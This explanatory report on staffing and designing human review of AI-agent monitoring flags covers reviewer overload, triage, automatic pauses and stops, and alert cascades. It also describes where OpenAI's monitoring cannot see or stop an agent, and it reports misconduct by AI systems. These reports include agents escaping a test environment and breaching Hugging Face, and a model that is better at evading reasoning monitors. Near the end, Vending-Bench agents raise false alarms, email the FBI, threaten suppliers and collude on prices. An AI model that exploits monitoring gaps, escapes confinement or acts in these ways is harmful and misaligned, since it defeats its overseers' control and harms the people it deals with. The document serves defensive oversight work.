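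Anthropic's test with planted commands is the closest human counterpart to Turan's curve. Anthropic reports that the paid testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The rate also falls in Turan's curve, but Turan's reviewer starts at 100%. Most of the testers' failures happened before a long session could have tired them.

Real reviewers may do better, since the testers worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own at stake. The testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have clicked faster than the others from the start. And Anthropic was comparing people with a product it sells.

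The company's usage data suggest that the kind of request also affects how users review it. Users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. Plans may contain more to object to, but users who routinely approve small requests can evidently still stop and think about a large one.

Frequent approval is also a poor sign that reviewers trust the AI. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A deployer that relaxes its controls because reviewers nearly always approve may be relying on approvals given out of boredom.

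More reviewers will not help if they cannot tell what a request would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

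In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants judged whether simulated computer security alarms were true or false. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. The second group's median precision was 47% lower and its median time on the task was 40% longer, but sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups.

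The mix of true and false alarms could explain the drop in precision. An analyst who accepts 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second, even if her judgement did not change.

The figure for the extra time is more useful to someone planning a review team. If reviewers in the invented example took 40% longer, each flag would take 14 minutes and the 181 flags would take about 42 hours, which is all the time the seven reviewers have.

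Analysts can also reach the right answer without being able to justify it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged the alarms correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. The 83% is a rough figure because the study covered only 12 people at one centre. Missing justifications are a problem for any organisation where the next reviewer or an appeal panel relies on the first reviewer's notes.

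Alarms overloaded staff in hospitals and industrial control rooms long before AI agents existed. Nurses work among monitors that sound for harmless changes, and a single fault in a plant can set off a burst of alarms. The industrial guide EEMUA 191 and the standard ISA-18.2 set benchmarks for how many alarms one operator should receive in a given period. A deployer of AI agents can also set a rate per person, but it needs its own number because the work is different. A plant alarm should come with a defined response, while a reviewer who receives a flag on an AI agent often has to work out what happened.

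### Load limits and slower agents

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load, with a separate limit for each risk level and time period. With the limit set at 80% of six hours, a reviewer in the invented example could take about 29 flags a day, and the team of seven about 200. The limit gives managers an early warning and gives some protection to the reviewer, who might otherwise be blamed for a miss at the end of an unmanageable queue.

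Organisations need to measure more than the number of flags reviewed, because reviewers can meet a target by reading less of each one. Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking how old the flags in the queue are, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the system. If the average review falls from ten minutes to three on the busiest days, the team is probably skimming. Ndichu and colleagues describe other ways overloaded security analysts cope, such as suppressing whole categories of alert or reading only those the software rates as severe. They propose measuring the share of alerts that nobody decides on, since a team may look fast and accurate because it never opens the difficult ones.

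A limit also needs a plan for the flags above it, or they will become the next day's backlog. Reid and colleagues propose slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers. New reviewers need training, so they are of little help the same day, but the organisation can slow its agents within seconds. Hospitals lack this option because they cannot reduce the number of emergencies while nurses catch up.

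When a reviewer is close to capacity, a small drop in the number of flags greatly shortens the wait for a decision. The reviewer who receives 5.7 flags an hour decides on each one an average of 3 hours 20 minutes after it arrives. If the agents slow down by a tenth and the flags fall in proportion, the average drops to about 70 minutes.

Slowing agents delays work, and at a benefits agency that could mean delayed rent. Pausing every agent because one is malfunctioning would be wasteful, and it would let an attacker shut down the service by provoking flags. The deployer should first slow the agent that is producing the flags, and then work that can wait. It should also decide in advance what happens to an action if nobody reviews it in time. *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action, because otherwise actions would go ahead without human review when the load is highest.

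### Planted test cases and rotation

Managers cannot tell from ordinary records how many harmful events their reviewers wrongly dismiss, but they can estimate this with planted test cases. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting artificial failures or known bad outputs into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Managers can also use past cases if someone first establishes the right answers with enough time and resources. Comparing those answers with the reviewers' decisions under normal load gives an estimate of how much the workload reduces their accuracy.

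Suppose the organisation in the invented example plants nine cases a day, which adds 5% to the queue and an hour and a half of review time. If the team catches 160 of the 180 cases planted over 20 working days, its detection rate is 89%, with a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 93%. But each reviewer will have reviewed only about 26 planted cases. If she caught 23, her interval is about 70% to 98%, which is far too wide to rank her against her colleagues. A month of planted cases can show whether the team has a problem, but it is a poor basis for disciplining individual reviewers.

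The organisation should plant harmless cases as well as harmful ones, or a reviewer who confirms every flag will get a perfect score. The harmful cases should range from obvious to subtle, and they have to look real, since reviewers will learn to recognise fakes that all follow one template. Approving a planted case should not cause any harm. In Anthropic's test, the vendor changed only the text on the tester's screen, so approving the planted command did not run it.

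Planted cases can also test a change to the alert system. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method of injecting synthetic attacks into a security operations centre to evaluate it. The test compares two configurations that raise the same alerts about the attack, one of which produces fewer irrelevant alerts. The analysts' reports give some indication of whether having fewer irrelevant alerts helps them.

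Rotation addresses fatigue more directly, by moving reviewers to other work before their judgement declines. It is hard to say how long they should review before a change. Turan's formula cannot be used to work this out, because it depends on the number of flags reviewed and has no term for rest. Frequent rotation could also do harm if reviewers have to pass on half-finished cases, since Ndichu and colleagues associate shift handovers with lost context and a peak in analysts' fatigue.

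An organisation can test whether its reviewers miss more as a shift goes on by spreading planted cases across the shift and comparing the detection rate in the first hour with the rate in the fifth. Reviewers who rotate out could do some of the agents' work by hand. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people, so that they stay engaged and keep the skills they need to judge the agents. At the benefits agency, a reviewer who still enters a few rents herself each week is more likely to notice when a landlord has quoted a weekly rent.

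### AI triage

AI triage can reduce the load more than any of the other remedies. The second check in the invented example is a form of triage, and each day it removes 9,899 false flags and saves about 1,650 hours of review.

Studies in computer security also report large reductions in review work. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, a system that groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can label a whole group at once. In tests on synthetic data and data from a real company, it reduced analysts' workload by about 90%. Another system cut the number of false positives in a company's logs by 53%, but its developers did not follow it over time. Only a small share of the 87 core studies in the survey comes from real operations, and the rest rely mostly on benchmarks, simulations or limited data.

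Triage can also help reviewers catch more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 study in which, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate was about 15% higher when people reviewed only selected cases than when they reviewed everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* attributes this to attention, since people who review every case have less time for each one.

The main objection to triage is that it moves the judgement to an earlier point that nobody sees. In the invented example, the second check dismisses 9,908 flags a day, including nine that are correct. No reviewer opens those nine, so the reviewers' error rates don't include them. The team could catch every harmful action in its queue while the organisation missed nine others a day.

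Ndichu and colleagues write that filters in real use should typically discard less than 2% of genuine threats. The hypothetical second check discards 10% of the correct flags it receives, so it would far exceed that limit despite saving so much work. Ambiguous cases are a particular weakness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the user's instructions were deliberately vague. A person's judgement would be most useful on ambiguous flags, but a triage system may settle them without asking anyone.

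Automation bias can also lead reviewers to repeat the triage system's mistakes on the flags they do read. If a flag is labelled "probably harmless", the reviewer may just confirm the label. An organisation can check for this by hiding the label on a sample of flags and comparing the decisions with those made when the label is visible.

The objection is weaker where the alternative is an overloaded person, because overloaded people also move the judgement to where others cannot see it. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A deployer can test a triage system, but it may not know about the shortcuts its staff have set up.

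Some systems hand part of the judgement back to people. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops an agent and asks the user after its automatic check has blocked the agent three times in a row or 20 times in one session. The user then judges a pattern of blocked actions instead of 20 separate requests. Actions that the check wrongly allows don't count towards the limit, so they don't trigger this review.

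To find wrongly dismissed flags, an organisation has to review the flags its triage system dismissed. Random sampling has the same drawback here as with unflagged activity, because a reviewer in the invented example would have to read about 1,100 dismissed flags to expect to find one that was correct. It is again better to review the dismissals closest to the threshold, provided the system records each one with its score and reason.

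Planted cases are useful here too, but only if they enter before the triage system, because cases planted in the reviewers' queue test only the reviewers. Suppose an organisation plants 100 harmful actions in its agents' activity. The first monitor flags 90, the second check passes on 81 of those, and the reviewers confirm 70. The software missed 19 and the reviewers missed 11, so hiring more reviewers could prevent at most 11 of the 30 misses.

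## Deciding what a flag may do without a person

Even with seven reviewers, the average flag in the invented example takes about 12 minutes to get a decision, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. The deployer therefore has to decide which actions the alert system may take before anyone has checked whether the flag is correct.

### The range of responses

The table lists seven responses in order of force.

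| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a delay | Can the deployer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Storage, and a mark against someone | Evidence may disappear | Yes |
| Notify a person | Minutes of attention | Harm continues unseen | Nothing to reverse except the lost time |
| Slow the agent down | Late work | More harmful actions get through | Yes |
| Pause the agent | Idle time and missed deadlines | The agent finishes the harmful action | Yes, if the system saves the agent's place |
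| Stop it for good | Someone must start the task again | Same as for a pause | No |
| Undo its changes | Loss of correct work | Other people rely on wrong data | Only with a copy of what the undo removed |
| Contact an outsider | Harm to the person named | A victim goes without help | No |

Even a flag that is only recorded can do harm, because a reviewer who sees five earlier flags on a tenant may suspect her of something when all five were false.

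OpenAI's products include several milder steps. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an extra automated check that can slow a response. The response continues after the check if OpenAI can provide it safely, and a notice about the check does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. According to OpenAI's developer *Changelog*, customers have been able to set a monthly spending cap since July 2026. Requests start to fail at the cap, and a separate alert warns staff before that happens.

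Undoing an agent's work is risky because it can remove correct changes along with errors. If the benefits agency had automatically restored the previous night's records, it would have lost the correct new addresses as well as the wrong rents. Contacting an outsider is even harder to undo. Partnership on AI classes sending communications as irreversible. A later cancellation can correct the message, but it can't reverse anything the recipient has already done in response.

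### A rule for choosing

The system should take the mildest step that keeps the harm from becoming permanent until a person can decide, and that step should be easier to reverse than the harm. If a reviewer will get to the flag in time, the system only needs to record it and notify her. If she won't, the system can slow or pause the agent. It should normally wait for a person before stopping the agent permanently, undoing the agent's actions or contacting anyone outside the organisation, because a pause gives it time to ask.

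The deployer still has to check that the step is worth its cost. The cost rule for raising a flag also works here, with different quantities:

p > C_step / (C_step + H_wait)

C_step is the cost of taking the step when the flag is false. H_wait is the harm the step would prevent in the time before a person decides. Later harm doesn't count, because the reviewer can still prevent it. The table applies the rule to three actions at the benefits agency, using invented costs.

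| Action and automatic step | C_step | H_wait | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads one file outside its task; pause the agent | £20 | £1 | 95% |
| Agent deletes 300 records with no backup; hold the deletion | £5 | £10,000 | 0.05% |
| Agent deletes 300 records that staff can restore; hold the deletion | £5 | £20 | 20% |
| Agent pays £900 into a new account just before midnight; hold that payment | £50 | £900 | 5.3% |
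| Same payment; hold the whole run of 4,000 payments | £200,000 | £900 | 99.6% |

Reading a file changes nothing, so the system should usually record it and let the agent continue. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a similar distinction in Claude Code, whose most cautious mode lets the agent read without asking but requires it to ask before most file edits, shell commands and network access. Reading becomes dangerous when the file is sensitive and the agent can also send email, because nobody can take back information once it has been sent. The agency should then hold the agent's outgoing messages but let it keep reading.

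For deletions, the backup matters more than the monitor. If the agency has a backup, it can let most deletions through and restore the few that were wrong, but without a backup it should hold a deletion on the slightest suspicion.

For payments, what a flag may do depends on timing and scope. At ten in the morning, the £900 is not due to leave until midnight, so H_wait is zero and a notification is enough. Just before midnight, the system should hold the payment even if suspicion is fairly low. It should not hold the whole run, because that would delay rent for 4,000 households to protect one.

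If nobody answers in time, *SARC* has the system refuse the action. OpenAI gives developers the same advice for agents that test computer security. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar default for its own research teams, which are expected to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority flag is false. Refusal is a poor default for rent payments, since a tenant whose payment never arrives may face eviction. The agency could instead pay last month's amount into the old account and sort out the difference later.

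### OpenAI's monitoring of Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with an automatic check that can stop the model's work on a customer's task. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, says the check reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misread its instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. The guide states that a flag shows only that the actions need review, not that the user broke a policy or that the agent departed from its instructions.

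The system's options depend on how the customer's software connects to the model. OpenAI offers two main interfaces, the Responses API and the older Chat Completions API. To block a conversation, the system has to recognise the next request as part of it. It can do so if the software uses at least one of three features: persisted reasoning, which carries the model's reasoning from one request to the next; WebSockets, which keep a connection open; or compaction, OpenAI's way of shortening a long conversation.

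| Connection | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can the system stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with any of the three features | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of them | Yes, and it can send alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

OpenAI's help page for users, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, lists only the first kind of connection as monitored. A customer with the second kind should not count on receiving alerts until OpenAI confirms which description is right.

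The gap in the last row is smaller than it looks, because Astra can call tools only through the Responses API. But a customer could ask the model to write commands as plain text through Chat Completions, then use its own program to run them. That setup would function as an agent, and this system would not monitor it.

#### Why the stop can come too late

The monitoring is asynchronous, so the agent keeps working while the check runs. An action may be complete before the system identifies a problem, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. The guide therefore tells developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

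OpenAI has published some figures on the speed of its internal monitoring, and it describes the customer version as parallel. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company replayed the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident. In a real case in September, the monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

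No outsider has published a check of the replay. If the figures are right, this kind of monitoring is fast enough for an attack that unfolds over a day, but it would be too slow to help the benefits agency stop a deletion that takes four seconds.

#### Pausing, ending and resuming

In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the system may pause a conversation. The user can then read the findings and compare them with what she asked for. If the option to continue is available and she believes the agent acted safely and as instructed, she can let it carry on, though the system may pause it again over another concern. If she can't tell whether the agent did so, OpenAI advises her to leave the task stopped.

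When the system ends a conversation, nobody can resume it, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the system detected something worse. OpenAI says this can happen on mobile, for example, or when the customer has chosen zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no record of the content. In those cases the company cannot provide a detailed explanation, so a customer that chose zero retention to protect its tenants' privacy gets less help in working out what went wrong. Conversations that the system stops in the API are also final.

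Leaving the choice to the user is convenient, but the user may be the wrong person to decide. A caseworker with forty letters left to process has a reason to press "continue", and she may not know what the agent has changed elsewhere. The benefits agency could allow only the service manager to approve continuing after a flag on destructive changes. Permission is narrower in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, where a user who overrides a refusal in Codex approves one retry of that exact action, and the automated reviewer examines it again and can still refuse.

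#### What the alert contains

A customer can also have alerts sent to its own staff through a webhook, an automatic message from OpenAI's server to a server that the customer runs. The message contains an alert ID and the time but no details, so the customer's software has to use the ID to fetch them.

OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* describes an alert that identifies the model, the request and the response, and puts the concern in one of four categories: potentially unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity, or "other". The alert may also include a reason, but this only restates the category in words, and it is blank under zero data retention. The alert contains no transcript. A reviewer at the benefits agency would learn that something destructive may have happened in a particular request, but would have to check the agency's own logs to find out which tenants were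 affected. If the agency kept no logs, she would have very little information.

The agency might also need two webhooks. A project administrator sets up the one that sends alerts for API traffic, while the owner of the ChatGPT workspace has to set up another for staff who use ChatGPT or sign in to Codex with it. Setting up either webhook does not turn on automatic stopping.

When `request_paused` is true in an alert, OpenAI has registered a block on the request. The field doesn't confirm that execution stopped, and it doesn't cover earlier actions, partly because much of an agent's work happens on the customer's machines. Suppose the model asks the agency's server to run a script that deletes 300 records, and the block comes a second later. OpenAI can refuse the next request, but the script is already running and will finish unless the agency stops it. The developer guide tells customers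 to check the state of the task and the tool records for themselves.

#### Later changes and other products

The changelog lists no further changes to this monitoring up to 5 November. On 30 October, however, OpenAI added a different safeguard to its Agents API, a service for running agents. Customers can have a model approve or deny certain tool requests before the agent carries them out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the company now monitors frontier models across most internal and external deployments.

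A newer model may be harder to monitor. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety documentation for Astra's successor, quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A monitor can still read the model's actions, but only after the agent has taken them.

Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before they happen. Anthropic also excludes some actions from automatic approval. No mode automatically approves a command to remove a critical folder, even the mode that skips nearly every other check. When Claude Code runs with nobody available to answer a prompt, it denies the command.

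Checking each action before it runs prevents the first harmful action as well as later ones, but the agent has to wait for each check, and the check can cover only what the agent has done so far. A monitor that runs alongside the agent can assess a whole sequence of actions that look innocent one at a time, but it adds to computing costs. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. An agency that lets agents delete records or pay rent has good reason to use both, and to reserve advance checks for steps that nobody can undo.

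### How a stop can do harm

So far, false stops have mostly wasted time. A stop can also leave things worse than if the work had been finished or never started.

Suppose the benefits agent is moving a tenant from one landlord to another. It closes the old tenancy, opens the new one and then redirects the payment. If the system stops it after the first step, the tenant has no landlord on file and no rent will be paid. The stop was correct if the agent was malfunctioning, but someone still has to repair the record before midnight. The agency can avoid this by having the database save all three steps or none, or by letting the agent finish all three before it pauses. The second option is unsafe if one of the steps is the harmful action.

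The damage can also spread to services that depend on the agent. The payment system needs a file of rents from the agent at 11 p.m. If the agent is on hold and the file never arrives, the payment system might pay nobody, or it might reuse yesterday's file with the wrong rents in it. The staff who run that system may know nothing about the flag. Before the agency lets a monitor stop an agent, it should list everything that relies on the agent's output and decide what each of those services will do without it.

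Automatic retries are a less visible risk. Much software repeats a failed request because most failures are temporary. When OpenAI's servers are overloaded, the error they return may include how long to wait before retrying. A safety stop produces a different error, and OpenAI warns developers not to retry the blocked task automatically. Software that handles both errors the same way may restart the task in a new conversation. If the agent had already sent a £900 payment before the safety stop, the second attempt could send another. Each retry could also set off a new alert.

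The agency can guard against double payment by giving each payment its own reference number and refusing any number already used. It should also plan for a stop in the middle of an answer. OpenAI notes that software receiving a response piece by piece can get an error after some of it has arrived. By then, a program that acts on each piece as it arrives may have carried out half an instruction.

A deployer can still use automatic stops, but it should rehearse them by stopping an agent at random points in a test copy of its systems and checking what state the records are in. C_step should include the cost of the repair time found in those rehearsals. If each false stop takes a member of staff two hours to clean up, a pause that seemed to cost £5 may cost £60, which would raise the threshold for the restorable deletion from 20% to 75%.

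### Stock-market trading halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic stops on a much larger scale. Their *circuit breakers* suspend trading when prices move too far, to prevent panic selling. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. because the market closes at 4 p.m.

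China introduced a tighter version on 4 January 2016. According to IBTimes India's *China halts stock trading after 7% slump activates circuit breaker* (2016), a 5% move in either direction in the CSI 300, an index of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

The market hit both limits on the first day. CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at about 13:13, and prices plunged again once trading resumed. Three days later, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016), the first halt came at 9:42 and the market closed for the day at around ten, leaving investors about 15 minutes of trading. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reported the same day that China had suspended the mechanism.

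Critics blamed a *magnet effect*. A trader who expects the market to close after a 7% fall knows she may be unable to sell until the next day, so she sells at 5% or 6% when she would otherwise have waited. If enough traders do the same, their sales push the index to the limit they feared.

Researchers disagree about whether this happened. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, find that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed trading from settling on a price, and contributed to volatility and speculation. They also describe how unequal information and an imbalance between buyers and sellers influence the magnet effect near the limits. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* uses prices from within the trading day and finds no magnet effect between the two limits. That result is evidence against a rush from the 5% limit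 to the 7% limit, where the critics' account is most plausible, but traders may still have hurried to sell before the first halt.

Traders also had another reason to sell that week. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* points out that a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on Friday 8 January, and that some analysts expected them to dump more than a trillion yuan of shares. A trader who wanted to get out before Friday would have sold early with or without a circuit breaker, so the speed of the fall cannot show whether the circuit breaker sped up selling. A better test is whether selling accelerated near the limits more than it did during equally large falls on days without a circuit breaker.

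The narrow gap between the limits was a problem whatever the traders' motives. After a 5% fall, prices in China had to drop only two more percentage points to close the market, while the first and second halts in the United States were six points apart. The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it paused an agent at three flags and stopped it for good at four, because an agent that resumed with the same fault would probably reach the fourth flag within minutes. The count should start again when a person approves the restart.

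The Chinese halt also ended after 15 minutes whether or not anything had changed. A timer makes sense for a market because traders can use the time to reconsider. An agent that misreads weekly rents will still misread them after 15 minutes, so its pause should last until someone has found the cause.

People who depend on an agent might rush their work when they expect a pause. Caseworkers who know that one more flag will pause their agent may push urgent cases through beforehand and check them less carefully. The agency could look for this in its records by comparing the number of cases staff submit just before a pause with the number they submit at the same hour on other days.

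## Keeping one alert from setting off others

Pausing an agent can quiet one monitor and set off several others. At the benefits agency, the payment system's monitor may flag the missing rent file, and the council's monitor may flag the agency's warning. This is an alert cascade if nobody has learned anything new about the agent in the meantime. Some of the extra alerts trigger responses that do more harm than the original fault.

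### How alerts spread

Some faults trip many monitors at once. When the agent enters weekly rents as monthly ones, one monitor flags the agent's log, another the fall in that night's total payments, and a third the tenants whose rent has dropped by three quarters. The service manager now has three warnings about one mistake, but they are not yet a cascade because none of the alerts caused another.

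An organisation can also mistake a repeat of its own alert for independent confirmation. The agency warns the council, and the council's triage agent raises an alert about the same tenants. The agency's reviewer sees the council's alert and concludes that two organisations have found the problem separately, although only the agency has looked at any records.

In other cases, the response to one alert triggers another. The agency pauses the agent, so the rent file doesn't arrive at 11 p.m. One monitor flags the missing file, and the payment system uses last month's figures instead. A fraud detector then flags payments to landlords whose tenants have moved out. Both monitors correctly detected something unusual, but the pause caused both problems.

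Finally, an AI agent may treat another agent's alarm as fact and escalate it. For example, the monitor writes that some rents "may be wrong". A triage agent shortens this to "wrong rents in payment data", and a third agent reports "corrupted payment data". A fourth, instructed to treat corrupted data as a possible attack, requests a shutdown of every system. A language model may reword a message each time it passes it on, and can easily drop the word "may", whereas a pressure alarm stays the same however many people receive it.

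### Counting the alerts

Let R be the average number of further alerts that each alert causes. The first alert causes R more, those cause R² more between them, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the average total, including the first alert, is:

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

| R | Average total from one alert |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In the invented example, 181 flags a day keep seven reviewers busy. If R were 0.5, the reviewers would receive 362 flags and the organisation would need 13 reviewers. Small reductions in R matter most when it is close to 1. Cutting it from 0.9 to 0.8 prevents five alerts for every original one, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents about a third of an alert.

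If R, the average number of new alerts each alert sets off, is above 1, the cascade can grow until something runs out, such as the agents' computing budget. Suppose R is 1.2 and each step takes a minute. After half an hour, one alert has led to about 1,400 on average, while seven reviewers have had time to decide on 21.

R, the average number of further alerts that each alert sets off, can rise above 1 even if no individual agent changes. If ten agents read each alert and each has an 8% chance of raising another, R is 0.8. Adding five such agents to the channel brings it to 1.2. R may also rise at night, when agents keep exchanging messages but no staff are there to close alerts.

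To estimate R, a deployer has to know which alerts monitors raised from their own data and which they raised in response to another alert. If 100 of last month's 400 alerts came from monitors' own data, each of those led to four alerts on average, counting itself, so R was 0.75. The deployer should also look at the largest cascades, because a low average doesn't rule them out. If nine alerts set off no others and a tenth leads to 91 in total, the average is still only ten.

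### When a copy looks like confirmation

Suppose a threat is real in 1 case out of 1,000, and a flag is 50 times more likely if the threat is real than if it isn't. The odds of a real threat start at 1 to 999. One flag multiplies the odds by 50, giving 50 to 999, or a probability of about 5%. A second, independent flag multiplies them by 50 again, giving 2,500 to 999, or about 71%. But if the second flag only copies the first, it would have followed the first whether or not the threat was real, so the probability stays at about 5%.

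Many pairs of monitors are only partly independent. Suppose each monitor detects 90% of real threats and flags 1.8% of harmless events, so a flag is 50 times as likely for a real threat as for a harmless event. If both read the same log, the second might repeat 45% of the first one's false alarms. Once the first had flagged an event, the second would then be only twice as likely to flag it if the threat were real as if it were a false alarm.

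| After the first flag, the reviewer gets | Probability of a real threat |
|---|---|
| A copy of it | 5% |
| A flag from a monitor that shares many of its errors | 9% |
| A flag from an independent monitor | 71% |
| No flag from an independent monitor that checked the same event | 0.5% |

The last row is as useful as the third. An independent monitor that finds nothing can end a false alarm quickly, provided it was working and would normally have detected the threat.

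Monitors that read overlapping material can report the same event twice. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes AI agents that manage vending machines in real offices while other AI agents watch for misbehaviour. To save money, each watching agent reads only a short stretch of messages, and the stretches overlap so that related messages stay together. One odd message in an overlap could therefore produce two reports, and a reviewer who counted them as two findings would be far too confident.

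### The NORAD false alarms

In 1979 and 1980, single errors in the US missile warning system reached many command posts at once. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, processed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to the other posts, including those at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack entered NORAD's live computers. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the attack appeared at four command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. Using the invented figures above, an officer who treated the four displays as independent flags would have been 99.98% sure of an attack. But all four showed the same error, so the correct figure would still have been 5%. Bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters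 took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

Staff at the warning center checked with the radar sites, which had detected no attack. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six minutes and attributes this to satellite data that did not confirm any missiles.

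The false alarm of 3 June 1980 started in equipment that only passed messages on. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explains that NORAD constantly tested its lines with messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and SAC's duty controller had bomber crews start their engines as a precaution.

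Within minutes, all four command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Their displays disagreed with one another, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the sensors had detected nothing. The posts could check the sensors because the satellites and the main radar for submarine missiles sent data directly to all four, as well as through NORAD. The other three posts received data from the remaining sensors only through NORAD.

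The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference triggers routine precautions of its own, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave. It took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), journalists at the time raised a worse possibility. Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond with their own, which American sensors would then detect. A US defence official did not rule out this "chain reaction", and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

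People stopped most alarms much earlier. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Only four led to a threat assessment conference, and none reached the final stage, which includes the president. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US government's auditors, the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980, when NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause. But a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that staff handled this second alarm without reaching that stage, although some SAC crews started their engines again.

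Independent sensors can still agree by coincidence. The National Security Archive cites Stanford professor Scott Sagan's argument that the false alarms could have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. Less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines during an exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States.

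### False alarms by AI agents

NORAD's officers doubted what they saw and checked it against another source. AI agents have sometimes failed to do this with much simpler problems. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested nine language models by having each run a simulated vending-machine business five times. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine with orders that hadn't arrived yet, and failed. A person could have waited for the delivery notice or checked the stock again later. Instead, the model looked for a support team that didn't exist, warned an "Executive Team" that the business was about to fail, and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging a $2 daily fee, the model wrote to the FBI to report a "cyber financial crime".

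CBS News reports that the email came from a simulation, before Anthropic put an agent in charge of its office shop, though it is sometimes described as something that happened in the shop. Backlund and Petersson describe it in one of Sonnet's five runs and give no count of similar messages. One case in five runs gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 72% for the rate, so it shows that this can happen but is almost no help in estimating how often.

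Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It then wrote every day threatening legal action, shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up with about half its starting money left. Memory limits don't seem to explain these failures, since models often stopped making sales well after their memory had filled up, and some stopped before it had.

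Newer models run the business much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 started it with $500 and finished with just over $8,000 on average. The reported misconduct has changed too. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competition between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in which models coordinated prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had suggested.

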